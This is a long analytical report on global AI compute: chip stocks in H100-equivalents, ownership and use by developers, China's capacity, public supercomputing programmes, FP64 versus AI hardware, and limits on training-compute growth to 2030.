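This isn't independent of the sales figures, because Epoch AI used them to work out the coverage, but the numbers are consistent. If sales kept to their trend, manufacturers had sold about 32 million H100-equivalents by the end of June 2026 and 40 million by the end of September. If installation takes three to six months, about 34 million of those would be operating in early December.

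### The survey of 500 AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues compiled an earlier record that covers a longer period, from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to large-scale AI training, and have a peak speed at least 1% of the leading system's, so the minimum speed rose every year. Chips qualified if they were on an existing list of such hardware or had features such as matrix units and fast memory.

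The dataset draws on company announcements, TOP500 entries, news reports and Epoch AI's list of notable models, collected partly with automated Google searches. It contains 501 systems, plus 225 older ones. The growth rates are based on only the 57 confirmed systems that were among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they opened.

| | Summit, Oak Ridge (January 2019) | xAI's Colossus (March 2025) | Trend per year |
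|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 peak | 3.5 exaFLOP/s | 200 exaFLOP/s | 2.5 times |
| Chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 1.6 times |
| Speed per chip | 0.125 petaFLOP/s | 1 petaFLOP/s | 1.6 times |
| Hardware cost | About $200 million | About $7 billion | 1.9 times |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 2.0 times |

Computing speed doubled every nine months, with about half the growth coming from more chips and half from faster ones. Cost and power use doubled roughly every year. Speed per watt improved by 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Cost estimates can be off by a factor of three.

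The estimated growth rate depends on the starting point. Growth from Summit to Colossus was only 1.9 times a year, because Summit was unusually large for its time. Pilz and colleagues found several other big machines from 2017 and 2018 that lay above their trend line, but their data for those years were too incomplete to include. Epoch AI's faster figure of 3.3 times a year covers a later period and follows only the record holder. Its error range includes Pilz and colleagues' figure of 2.5, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

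Assuming 40% utilisation, the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs of the time required. Even record-setting runs therefore probably used only part of a developer's biggest machine or left it free for other work much of the time.

The survey's main limitation is that it covers only 10% to 20% of all qualifying capacity, by Pilz and colleagues' estimate. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably includes a larger share of government machines than of company ones, since governments publish more. A single new entry can change the totals noticeably. Still, the rise in companies' share of capacity, from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, is too large to be just a result of incomplete data.

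The survey attributes about 75% of the capacity to the United States and 15% to China, but the gap depends on the unit. American machines had about five times the combined speed of Chinese ones in FP16, and nearly eight times in H100-equivalents (850,000 against 110,000). Pilz and colleagues calculated H100-equivalents by measuring each chip in the shortest format it supports and dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed, so a chip without 8-bit arithmetic counts for only half as much as it would in an FP16 comparison.

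### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, mostly from these five companies.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership explains how it divides the chips among companies. Nvidia tells investors that its five largest cloud and internet customers account for a little over half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each company's share. Epoch AI checks those estimates against the companies' capital spending. For instance, if Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips in 2025 than in 2024, even though it was rapidly expanding its AI work. Epoch AI considered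 this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%.

The estimate credits all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, which helps bring the five companies' share to 71%. This could overstate Google's holdings in 2026, because Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Use is harder to estimate than ownership. Epoch AI gives these figures for December 2025, covering research, training and inference:

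| Developer | Capacity it could use, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts those figures into computing capacity based on the chips OpenAI was probably renting, and finds roughly fourfold growth each year. OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16 billion in 2025 leads to a similar estimate. Neither method includes the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, which could add about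 25%.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use many of their AI chips for other work. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, but about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business. Meta owned about 2.3 million and uses many of them to choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram.

Together, the five developers could use about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% to 51% of the capacity that was operating, depending on how long chips take to install. The rest runs other companies' models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and scientific software.

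Epoch AI hasn't published equivalent figures for late 2026, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity has clearly grown a great deal. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In May, outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of power to computing, that would be about 5 million H100-equivalents each, and more efficient chips could raise it to 7 million.

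Data on individual sites also suggest that Anthropic's capacity is growing. Four sites for which Epoch AI's database lists no other user were due to have about 1.8 million by September, 50% more than the estimated total available to Anthropic nine months earlier. One of the four is Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

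### China

Estimates put China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 6% to 10%. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to New York Times figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is 6% of all chips sold by then. Epoch AI calculates from customs records and domestic production data that about 10% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The New York Times figures don't count smuggled chips, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

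The third estimate is the official Chinese total for September 2026, which equals about 2.6 million H100-equivalents if it refers to FP16. That would be 8% of the 34 million operating worldwide. At the official growth rate, the total would have been about 1.05 million in September 2025, close to the figure for Chinese companies in December 2025.

Epoch AI's November 2026 profile *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, all from Huawei's own Ascend chips. That is more than three times JUPITER's capacity and about 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's database includes a larger Chinese site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, which has about 130,000.

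Horinger can draw 170 megawatts, 18% as much as Colossus 2, and it needs about two and a half times as much power to do the same amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion, but this is weak evidence of what Huawei paid, because Epoch AI multiplied the site's power by $38 billion per gigawatt, the rate it uses for American sites. Epoch AI expects the site's power to double and its capacity to reach 141,000 by early 2028.

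Huawei can't make enough chips to close the gap soon because its output depends on high-bandwidth memory, which China produces in small quantities. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But by 2028 Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei's total would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's.

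If Huawei's share is still that small in 2026, it can't account for much of China's recent growth. Manufacturers are on course to sell roughly 30 million H100-equivalents worldwide this year, and one per cent of that is 300,000. The official Chinese total rose by about 1.5 million in the year to September. In that case, most of the increase must have come from imports or other Chinese manufacturers, unless the official count is looser than Epoch AI's.

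Imports could therefore change China's position faster than domestic production could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, considers a case in which the United States allows three million H200 chips into China in 2026. These chips would add more capacity than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and would more than double the official total for September.

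Chinese developers would probably welcome Western chips, particularly for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that for at least a few years developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them.

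## How supercomputing research and commercial AI influence each other

Public supercomputing research has given AI companies some of the hardware and software they use, but there is little evidence that it sped up their access by much. Commercial AI has had a larger and more easily measured influence on supercomputing. AI companies buy so many chips that manufacturers design mainly for them, and scientists who need double precision must adapt to AI hardware or pay for something else.

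### Public money for chips and networks

Officials and chip makers often justify public spending on supercomputers partly by its benefits for commercial AI. If the spending really speeds up frontier AI, three things must be true:

- public research produces useful components and software
- AI companies adopt them
- the companies would not have had them as soon otherwise

The US Department of Energy ran a series of programmes that paid companies to develop technology for the first exascale machines. These programmes are a good test of how supercomputing research and commercial AI influence each other. The table uses figures from the Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

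| Programme | Awards | Public money | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward | 2012 | $62.5 million | Processors, memory and storage |
| DesignForward | 2013 | $25.4 million | Networks between nodes |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | $99.2 million | Nodes and memory |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | $10 million | Whole systems |
| PathForward | 2017 | About $260 million | Turning designs into products |

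The government spent about $455 million across five rounds. It paid at most 60% of the cost of each project, and the companies paid the rest and kept the intellectual property. AMD, IBM and Intel took part in all five rounds, and Nvidia in four.

*A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte et al., 2023) describes which of AMD's ideas worked. In 2012 the company planned a single package containing a CPU, a GPU and stacked memory, with a peak of 12 teraFLOP/s in FP64. An exascale machine would have needed at least 83,334 of them. Frontier, which reached an exaFLOP/s in 2022, instead has 9,408 nodes, each with one CPU and four separate GPUs of 47.9 teraFLOP/s each. AMD later shipped the combined package as the MI300A, which El Capitan uses.

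Several ideas failed or came too early. The first design included a large, slow memory that keeps its contents without power. AMD asked the department's programmers which data they used most, so that it could keep those data in fast memory. Their answers often didn't help, because the most heavily used data were already in the processor's small on-chip caches. AMD dropped the slow memory. Optical links inside the package and arithmetic units inside memory chips weren't ready in time.

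Other work did reach products. AMD's researchers explored how to design a GPU that never had to draw graphics, and the company now sells a separate line of GPUs, CDNA, for science and AI. Studies of memory faults in working supercomputers helped AMD and memory makers improve the error correction in HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory, and the industry's standards body adopted the design. The programmes also helped pay for Slingshot, a network that Cray began and HPE finished, and for Intel's DAOS storage software.

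### What AI companies adopted

The improved error correction was probably adopted most widely. Nvidia's H100 uses HBM3, so companies that train models on H100s benefit from a standard that public research helped to shape. Microsoft adopted AMD's MI200 series, the GPU generation used in Frontier, for AI training on its cloud in 2022, and Oracle has ordered AMD's later MI355X. But Nvidia, Google and Amazon supply most of the chips that train frontier models.

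Slingshot and DAOS are still used mostly in public supercomputers. All three American exascale machines use Slingshot, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory plans to use both in Discovery.

The department also paid Nvidia for research on networks and, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE Extreme-Scale Technology Acceleration*, on nodes. The Exascale Computing Project doesn't name an Nvidia product that came out of this work, so outsiders can't easily tell how it affected the chips that AI companies buy.

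Communication software is a clear link between supercomputing research and commercial AI. Scientific programmers developed the Message Passing Interface (MPI) in the early 1990s as a standard way for a supercomputer's processors to exchange data. One of its operations, all-reduce, adds up numbers held by every processor and gives each one the total. AI training uses the same operation to average gradients across chips. Nvidia's NCCL library, which AI developers use for this, provides much the same set of operations as MPI.

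Supercomputing researchers had also worked out how to do an all-reduce efficiently. Suppose four chips each hold a full set of gradients. If three of them send their sets to the fourth, it receives three sets, and with a thousand chips it would receive 999. In a ring, each chip instead splits its set into four parts and passes one part at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After three steps, each part of the total is complete on one chip, and three more steps copy the parts to every chip. Each chip sends six quarter-sets, or one and a half sets. With N chips, each sends 2(N − 1)/N sets, which is always less than two. Engineers at the Chinese company Baidu brought the ring method from supercomputing to deep learning in 2017.

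### Would AI companies have had it as soon anyway?

There is little evidence on timing, and most of it comes from people who funded the work or received the funding. Si Hammond, a Department of Energy manager who worked on PathForward, said that products became available much sooner than they would have otherwise, but he was talking about high-performance computing, not AI. Nvidia's Matthew Bolitho said that PathForward gave the company a mandate to work immediately on technologies it had been considering for the future. The project's account doesn't estimate how much time the programmes saved.

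The laboratories concluded in their own final assessment that PathForward had met its goals, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment*. Some of the details are company secrets. The project's published claims can also be generous. It says Frontier uses 14.5 megawatts per exaFLOP/s, whereas Loh and colleagues calculate 19.2 from the machine's HPL score. Both figures are within the programme's target of 20.

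AI companies would probably have had much of this technology anyway. AMD says the industry was already moving towards GPU computing in 2012, and that AMD was well on the way to selling GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. Google received none of the awards, yet it built training machines with high-bandwidth memory and its own chip-to-chip links in 2017. The department wasn't trying to help AI companies either. Loh and colleagues write that it wanted to avoid paying for work that would benefit other markets much more than its own scientists.

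Public funding was small for a company like Nvidia. PathForward spent an average of about $14 million a year on each of its six companies. AMD had more need of the help because it lost money every year from 2012 to 2016, and FastForward 2 alone gave it $32 million. Public funding may well have sped up the development of AMD's scientific and AI chips, and AI companies gained a second supplier of GPUs. It probably sped up frontier AI as a whole much less, because the main suppliers had the money and strong commercial reasons to do similar work themselves.

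### Summit

A head start in hardware doesn't necessarily help a public laboratory in AI. Oak Ridge started using Nvidia GPUs when it installed its Titan supercomputer in 2012. Titan's successor, Summit, opened in 2018 with 27,648 Nvidia V100s and was the world's leading AI supercomputer in early 2019.

Pilz and colleagues give Summit's peak FP16 performance as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s in a footnote, which is ten times too high. It would mean about 1,270 teraFLOP/s for each of Summit's V100 GPUs, more than an H100, which came out five years later. Oak Ridge's own figure is 3.3 × 10^18 (Atchley 2018, *Summit Architecture Overview*), and WikiChip Fuse calculates 3.456 × 10^18 from 125 teraFLOP/s per chip (*ORNL’s 200-petaFLOPS Summit Supercomputer Has Arrived, To Become World’s Fastest*). The error seems to be confined to the footnote, since Pilz and colleagues use nearly the same number in their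 main table, and their statement that xAI's Colossus was over 50 times as fast is correct only with the lower figure.

Summit reached 445 petaFLOP/s on an early version of HPL-MxP in 2019, about 13% of its FP16 peak and three times its HPL score. A genomics program on the same machine reached 1.88 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision, or 54% of that peak.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Summit could have done that much computation in three days at 35% utilisation, but OpenAI trained the model on Microsoft's machines. Oak Ridge had built Summit for many kinds of science, and the lab had no commercial reason to train a large language model or team assembled to do it.

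Summit is also weak evidence that public purchases led the development of AI hardware. Nvidia's V100 made up more than 90% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset between 2019 and 2021, so laboratories and companies were using the same chip. The purchase of 27,648 V100s for Summit surely helped Nvidia's business, but Nvidia had already added matrix units to the chip for the AI market and was selling it to cloud companies before Summit opened.

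### AI chips and double precision

Since then Nvidia has shifted its chip designs further towards AI. Dongarra and colleagues list peak FP64 speeds that fell from 67 to 40 to 33 teraFLOP/s over three generations. FP16 speed rose from 989 to 4,000 teraFLOP/s over the same period.

The fall in FP64 speed mainly affects programs that multiply large FP64 matrices. The H200 reached 67 teraFLOP/s with its matrix units, which ran FP64 twice as fast as its ordinary vector units. Matrix units in the newer chips don't have this advantage, so these programs have lost half their peak speed, while programs that use the vector units have seen almost no change.

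AI demand has benefited programs limited by memory bandwidth. The H200's memory can supply enough data for 0.8 teraFLOP/s of sparse work like the HPCG benchmark, while Vera Rubin's can supply enough for 3.7 teraFLOP/s, or 4.6 times as much. Even at that rate, the work uses only about 11% of Vera Rubin's FP64 capacity.

### The slowdown in the TOP500

AI companies may also be making it harder for research centres to get any chips. The November list had 27 new systems, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The list's combined HPL speed rose by 4.4% in six months. According to ITPro, the organisers attribute the small number of new systems to AI demand, which has made memory and other components hard to get. They also describe a shift from machines built for the hardest single problems towards AI data centres that run many jobs at once.

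The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because turnover was falling long before the AI boom. TOP500 (2020) reported a record low in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown to 2008, around the time shrinking transistors stopped making chips faster without extra heat. Later machines offered less improvement, so centres had less reason to replace their old ones. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) adds that owners had for years been losing interest in submitting scores.

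Some buyers may also be waiting for Vera Rubin and the MI430X. Research centres can still get accelerators, since the number of systems on the list that use them rose from 275 to 291. Evidence that suppliers had delayed or cancelled research centres' orders would settle how much of the drop is due to AI. Without it, the most likely explanation is that AI demand worsened a decline that had already begun.

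### The public share of AI supercomputing

In Pilz and colleagues' data, the public sector owned about 60% of AI supercomputer performance in 2019 and 15% to 20% in 2025. The lower figure leaves out machines with both public and private owners or with substantial government funding. The leading AI supercomputer each June from 2019 to 2023 was publicly owned (Summit, China's Sunway OceanLight or Frontier). By June 2024, it was one of Meta's.

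The leading public supercomputers became 1.9 times as fast each year, compared with 2.7 times for companies' machines. El Capitan's peak FP16 performance was 22% of Colossus's in March 2025 and is now about 4% of Colossus 2's. Governments spent about $600 million each on Frontier and El Capitan, while Colossus cost about $7 billion.

The true public share is probably much lower than 15%, because the survey misses more company machines than public ones. If the 10% to 20% of capacity it covers includes nearly every public machine, the public sector owned roughly 1.5% to 4% of the total in 2025.

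Pilz and colleagues write that academics have less access to large machines as a result, because renting thousands of chips from a cloud company is expensive even for a short time. They write that governments also know less about AI development, since companies publish less than laboratories do, and they suggest requiring companies to report the size of their largest machines.

The US Department of Energy has also changed how it works with chip makers. Under PathForward, it helped companies pay for research. For the Lux supercomputer, AMD shared the cost in return for computing time. The department says such partnerships can cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months. Oak Ridge has also kept the older approach with New Frontiers, a series of calls for vendor research planned to run from late 2024 to 2030.

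### What scientists should do about it

Supercomputing specialists disagree about how to respond to chips built for AI. They can adapt their programs to AI hardware, emulate double-precision (FP64) arithmetic in software, buy chips that keep more FP64 circuitry, or build their own processors.

| Chip | FP64 vector | FP64 matrix, in hardware | FP64 matrix, emulated | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 33.5 | 67 | – | 989 |
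| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 40 | 150 | 2,250 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 33 | 33 | 200 | 4,000 |
| AMD MI430X (projected) | Over 200 | – | – | – |

All speeds are peaks in teraFLOP/s. The emulated figures come from Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*.

Dongarra and colleagues, who favour using AI hardware, point out that scientists have faced this kind of change before, and that those who clung to specialised vector supercomputers, or refused to rewrite their programs for machines that pass messages between processors, suffered for the delay. JUPITER, built from Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, is evidence that commercial AI hardware can do conventional science well. It reaches an exaFLOP/s on HPL using 15.8 megawatts, which makes it the most energy-efficient exascale machine. But later Nvidia generations have less FP64 matrix speed, so a buyer can't infer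 from JUPITER's result how a Vera Rubin machine would perform.

Nvidia's answer is to emulate FP64 in software. It says its libraries can reach 200 teraFLOP/s in FP64 matrix multiplication on Vera Rubin, six times the speed of its FP64 hardware. Dan Ernst, who directs Nvidia's supercomputing products, says the results are at least as accurate as those of FP64 matrix hardware (Gülen, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in this being true, because it can then devote more of each chip to AI.

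Multiplying all the pieces of two FP64 numbers takes 64 products, which would limit the B200 to about 70 teraFLOP/s. To reach its figure of 150 teraFLOP/s, it can do only about 30 products, so the software probably skips those of the least significant pieces, which barely affect the rounded answer. Skipping them is fairly safe when the numbers in a matrix are of similar size but can lose accuracy when they vary widely, so an accurate result on one program doesn't guarantee one on another.

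Emulation also speeds up only matrix multiplication. A post in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *Nvidia and fp64?* explains that Nvidia's version of HPL uses emulation, but HPL is close to a best case. A molecular simulation that relies on vector units would still run at 33 teraFLOP/s at most.

AMD is betting that enough customers want native FP64 units. AMD (2026) projected more than 200 teraFLOP/s of native FP64 speed for the MI430X, and by July its engineers estimated 8.7 times Vera Rubin's speed, or nearly 290 teraFLOP/s. Scientists could run existing programs at that speed without checking whether emulation is accurate enough for each one. AMD expects to sell the chip in 2027, so these figures are still projections.

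El Capitan's MI300A is the best measured example of a chip that serves both simulation and AI, since the machine does well on both HPL and HPL-MxP. Eni, a private company, has also chosen the chip for simulation. Its new HPC7, which ranks sixth in the TOP500, uses the same design as El Capitan.

LineShine's builders departed furthest from commercial AI hardware by designing their own CPU, which avoids American GPUs and the need to copy data to a separate chip. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine was the first machine to exceed two exaFLOP/s on HPL using only CPUs.

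LineShine's design makes it less energy-efficient than El Capitan. It does 52.1 gigaFLOP/s per watt on HPL, 15% less. Judging roughly by the power each machine drew on HPL, LineShine is also about 11% less efficient on HPCG, although it holds the HPCG record, and does only a third as much mixed-precision work per watt. Few countries could copy the design, since they would need their own processor designers and a factory willing to make a chip that sells in small numbers.

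Whether Nvidia or AMD is right depends largely on how many scientific programs are limited by FP64 vector speed. RIKEN's records from Fugaku suggest that few are, because hardly any long jobs used more than 30% of the machine's peak. The rest would benefit more from faster memory than from extra FP64 units. But the records don't measure the scientific value of each job, and some programs, such as the molecular simulation program GENESIS, would still gain from faster vector units.

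Public buyers are split between the two chips. Some American laboratories chose Vera Rubin, and so did Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, according to NVIDIA. Once both kinds of machine are running, scientists will be able to run the same programs on each and compare time, energy use and accuracy.

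## Can training compute keep growing to 2030?

Training compute will probably keep growing until 2030, but it is unlikely to keep growing fivefold each year. The largest sites have been growing more slowly than that. Developers have made up much of the difference by running their chips for longer, which stops being worthwhile after about nine months. They can also link several sites, but then the sites' total capacity becomes the limit, which depends mostly on how fast investors raise their spending.

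Some forecasters extend the past trend, which takes little work but gives no warning when a cause of past growth is about to run out. Others estimate which input will run out first. This gives a warning, but the estimates go out of date quickly when suppliers expand.

### Extending a fitted line

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030, starting from xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. Colossus 2 provides a first check on that projection after 20 months.

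| | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend for November 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Projection for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 peak (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^20 | 1.1 to 1.5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Chips | 200,000 | 440,000 | At least 440,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 300 MW | 950 MW | 946 MW, without cooling | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $20 billion | About $16 billion for the chips alone | $200 billion |

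The number of chips, the power and probably the cost are close to the trend. The speed is 20% to 60% ahead of it, mainly because each Nvidia Blackwell chip does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, compared with the 2.2 times implied by the trend.

The projection has held up well so far, but small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in size by 2030. Pilz and colleagues' rate of 2.5 times a year would lead to a site with about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found a rate of 3.3 times a year for the largest site, which would lead to about 120 million, three times the total manufacturers had sold by September 2026. Epoch AI's range of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year gives 29 million to 650 million.

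Construction plans are a better guide for the next year or so. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, to lead in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The record would then have grown about 2.2 times a year since Colossus 2. That is closer to Pilz and colleagues' rate than to Epoch AI's own trend, which would reach about 5.3 million by then. Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that could take the lead and concluded that the record is unlikely to grow faster than its trend through 2028.

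### The gap between sites and training runs

If training compute grows fivefold a year and the computing power of the largest site grows 3.3-fold, the remaining factor of about 1.5 a year must come from something else. The growth rate for sites is uncertain. At 2.3-fold a year, the remaining factor would be 2.2, and at 5.1-fold nothing else would be needed.

Training compute has grown faster than supercomputer performance because training runs also got longer. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the performance of the fastest company-owned machines grew 3.0-fold a year, and the length of the largest runs grew 1.4-fold a year. The product matches the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute over the period.

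If longer runs alone supplied a factor of 1.5 a year, a 90-day run would grow to ten months in three years. If better utilisation supplied it instead, a site that starts at 35% of peak would need to exceed 100% after about two and a half years. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles peak speed, which would supply the same growth for about 20 months, but developers can make that switch only once, and many already have.

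Very long runs have a cost of their own. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget wants the best model it can have by a certain date. An earlier start gives the chips more time but commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so a dollar spent on training becomes about 4.05 times as effective each year. The value of a run that lasts T years and ends on the chosen date is then proportional to:

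**T × 4.05^(−T)**

This is highest at T = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's median estimate is also 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14. If run length follows Epoch AI's trend, frontier developers would reach that limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between 2025 and 2029.

The limit is soft. By the same formula, a run of six months or a year is only about 6% worse than one of the best length. The 16-month runs that Pilz and colleagues say the trend would produce by 2030 would be about 21% worse. Developers can also add newly bought chips partway through a run. But a long run delays a product's release in a fast-moving market, and in its power forecast Epoch AI expects run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year through 2030.

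### What seemed feasible in 2024

The best-known attempt to find the first limit is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, about as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each input would allow:

| Input | What might be available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
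|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | Networks of the time | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Adding chips can't remove the limit in the last row, because each update has to wait for data to pass through every layer of the model and back. Processing more text per update spreads that delay over more tokens, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves each update very little.

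Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on training compute and chips the second. Its power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the run needed 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would do 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

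The table below compares that estimate with the other projections. It assumes that Pilz and colleagues' 2030 machine reaches 35% utilisation.

| Basis | Largest run in mid-2030 (FLOP) | Growth per year since Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold trend extended from Grok 4 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 5 times |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 2 × 10^29 | 3.4 times |
| Pilz and colleagues' machine for 8.6 months | 1.6 × 10^29 | 3.2 times |
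| Pilz and colleagues' machine for 90 days | 5 × 10^28 | 2.6 times |

Even with a run of the most profitable length, the projected machine would do only about a ninth of what the fivefold trend requires.

Epoch AI has since published several revisions, not all in the same direction. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, still concluded that all the main trends could continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gave for a change of pace were investor sentiment or tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. Epoch AI's newer work puts less emphasis on power as a constraint and more on money and construction time.

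### Power

In 2024, Epoch AI underestimated how fast AI companies would find electricity. It expected American data centres to have about 30 GW for AI in 2030. AI data centres worldwide reached about that much in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If 70% of that capacity was in the United States, the country was two-thirds of the way to the 2030 figure with more than four years left.

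Finding enough electricity in one place is harder. 9 GW would be less than 2% of the 477 GW that American power stations produced on average in 2023, but no existing factory or data centre draws that much. The Grand Coulee Dam, the country's largest power plant, can produce 6.8 GW. One of the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carries 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

Utilities are also slow to connect large sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take more than 55 months, yet Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site can be built in about two years. Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power on site, usually as a stopgap until the grid can supply them. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI site with more than a gigawatt of on-site generation.

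The queue might shorten if data centres agreed to use less power when the grid is busiest. One study that Epoch AI cites found that the existing American grid could supply 76 GW of new data centres if they did this for about 22 hours a year. Most of that capacity comes in pieces of a few hundred megawatts, so power is more likely to determine where developers put their chips than how many they can run.

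### Chips and memory

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that annual chip production would be between 7.4 million and 144 million in 2030. A machine with two million chips would take between 1% and 27% of that, which is not an extraordinary share.

The fivefold trend is much more demanding. A run of 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP lasting 8.6 months at 35% utilisation would need about 180 million H100-equivalents. If the stock of about 34 million operating in late 2026 grew 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 840 million by mid-2030. One developer would have to use more than a fifth of them for a single run.

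Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years and that building a new state-of-the-art one takes four to five. Work on a new factory that would supply chips for a 2030 training run would have to be under way already.

In 2024, Epoch AI named two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. Memory was still scarce in November 2026, when the organisers of the TOP500 blamed AI demand for the shortage. The hourly price of renting a GPU had also risen by about 30% in the first months of that year. The increase shows that demand grew faster than supply, but not which component was short.

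Developers can expand their computing capacity faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as the world's. Other leading developers also want more chips, so the two companies would reach that limit sooner.

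### Money

Epoch AI expects the companies that build AI data centres to spend almost $1 trillion a year by the end of 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. For the largest developers' capacity to keep quadrupling after they had used up the spare supply, that spending would have to more than double each year. If it doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that could happen only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth.

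The largest cloud companies already put most of the cash from their operations into capital spending. Between spring 2023 and early 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash grew 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending would catch up with operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's had already done so, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. All five companies are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years, but a company that spends more cash than it takes in has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

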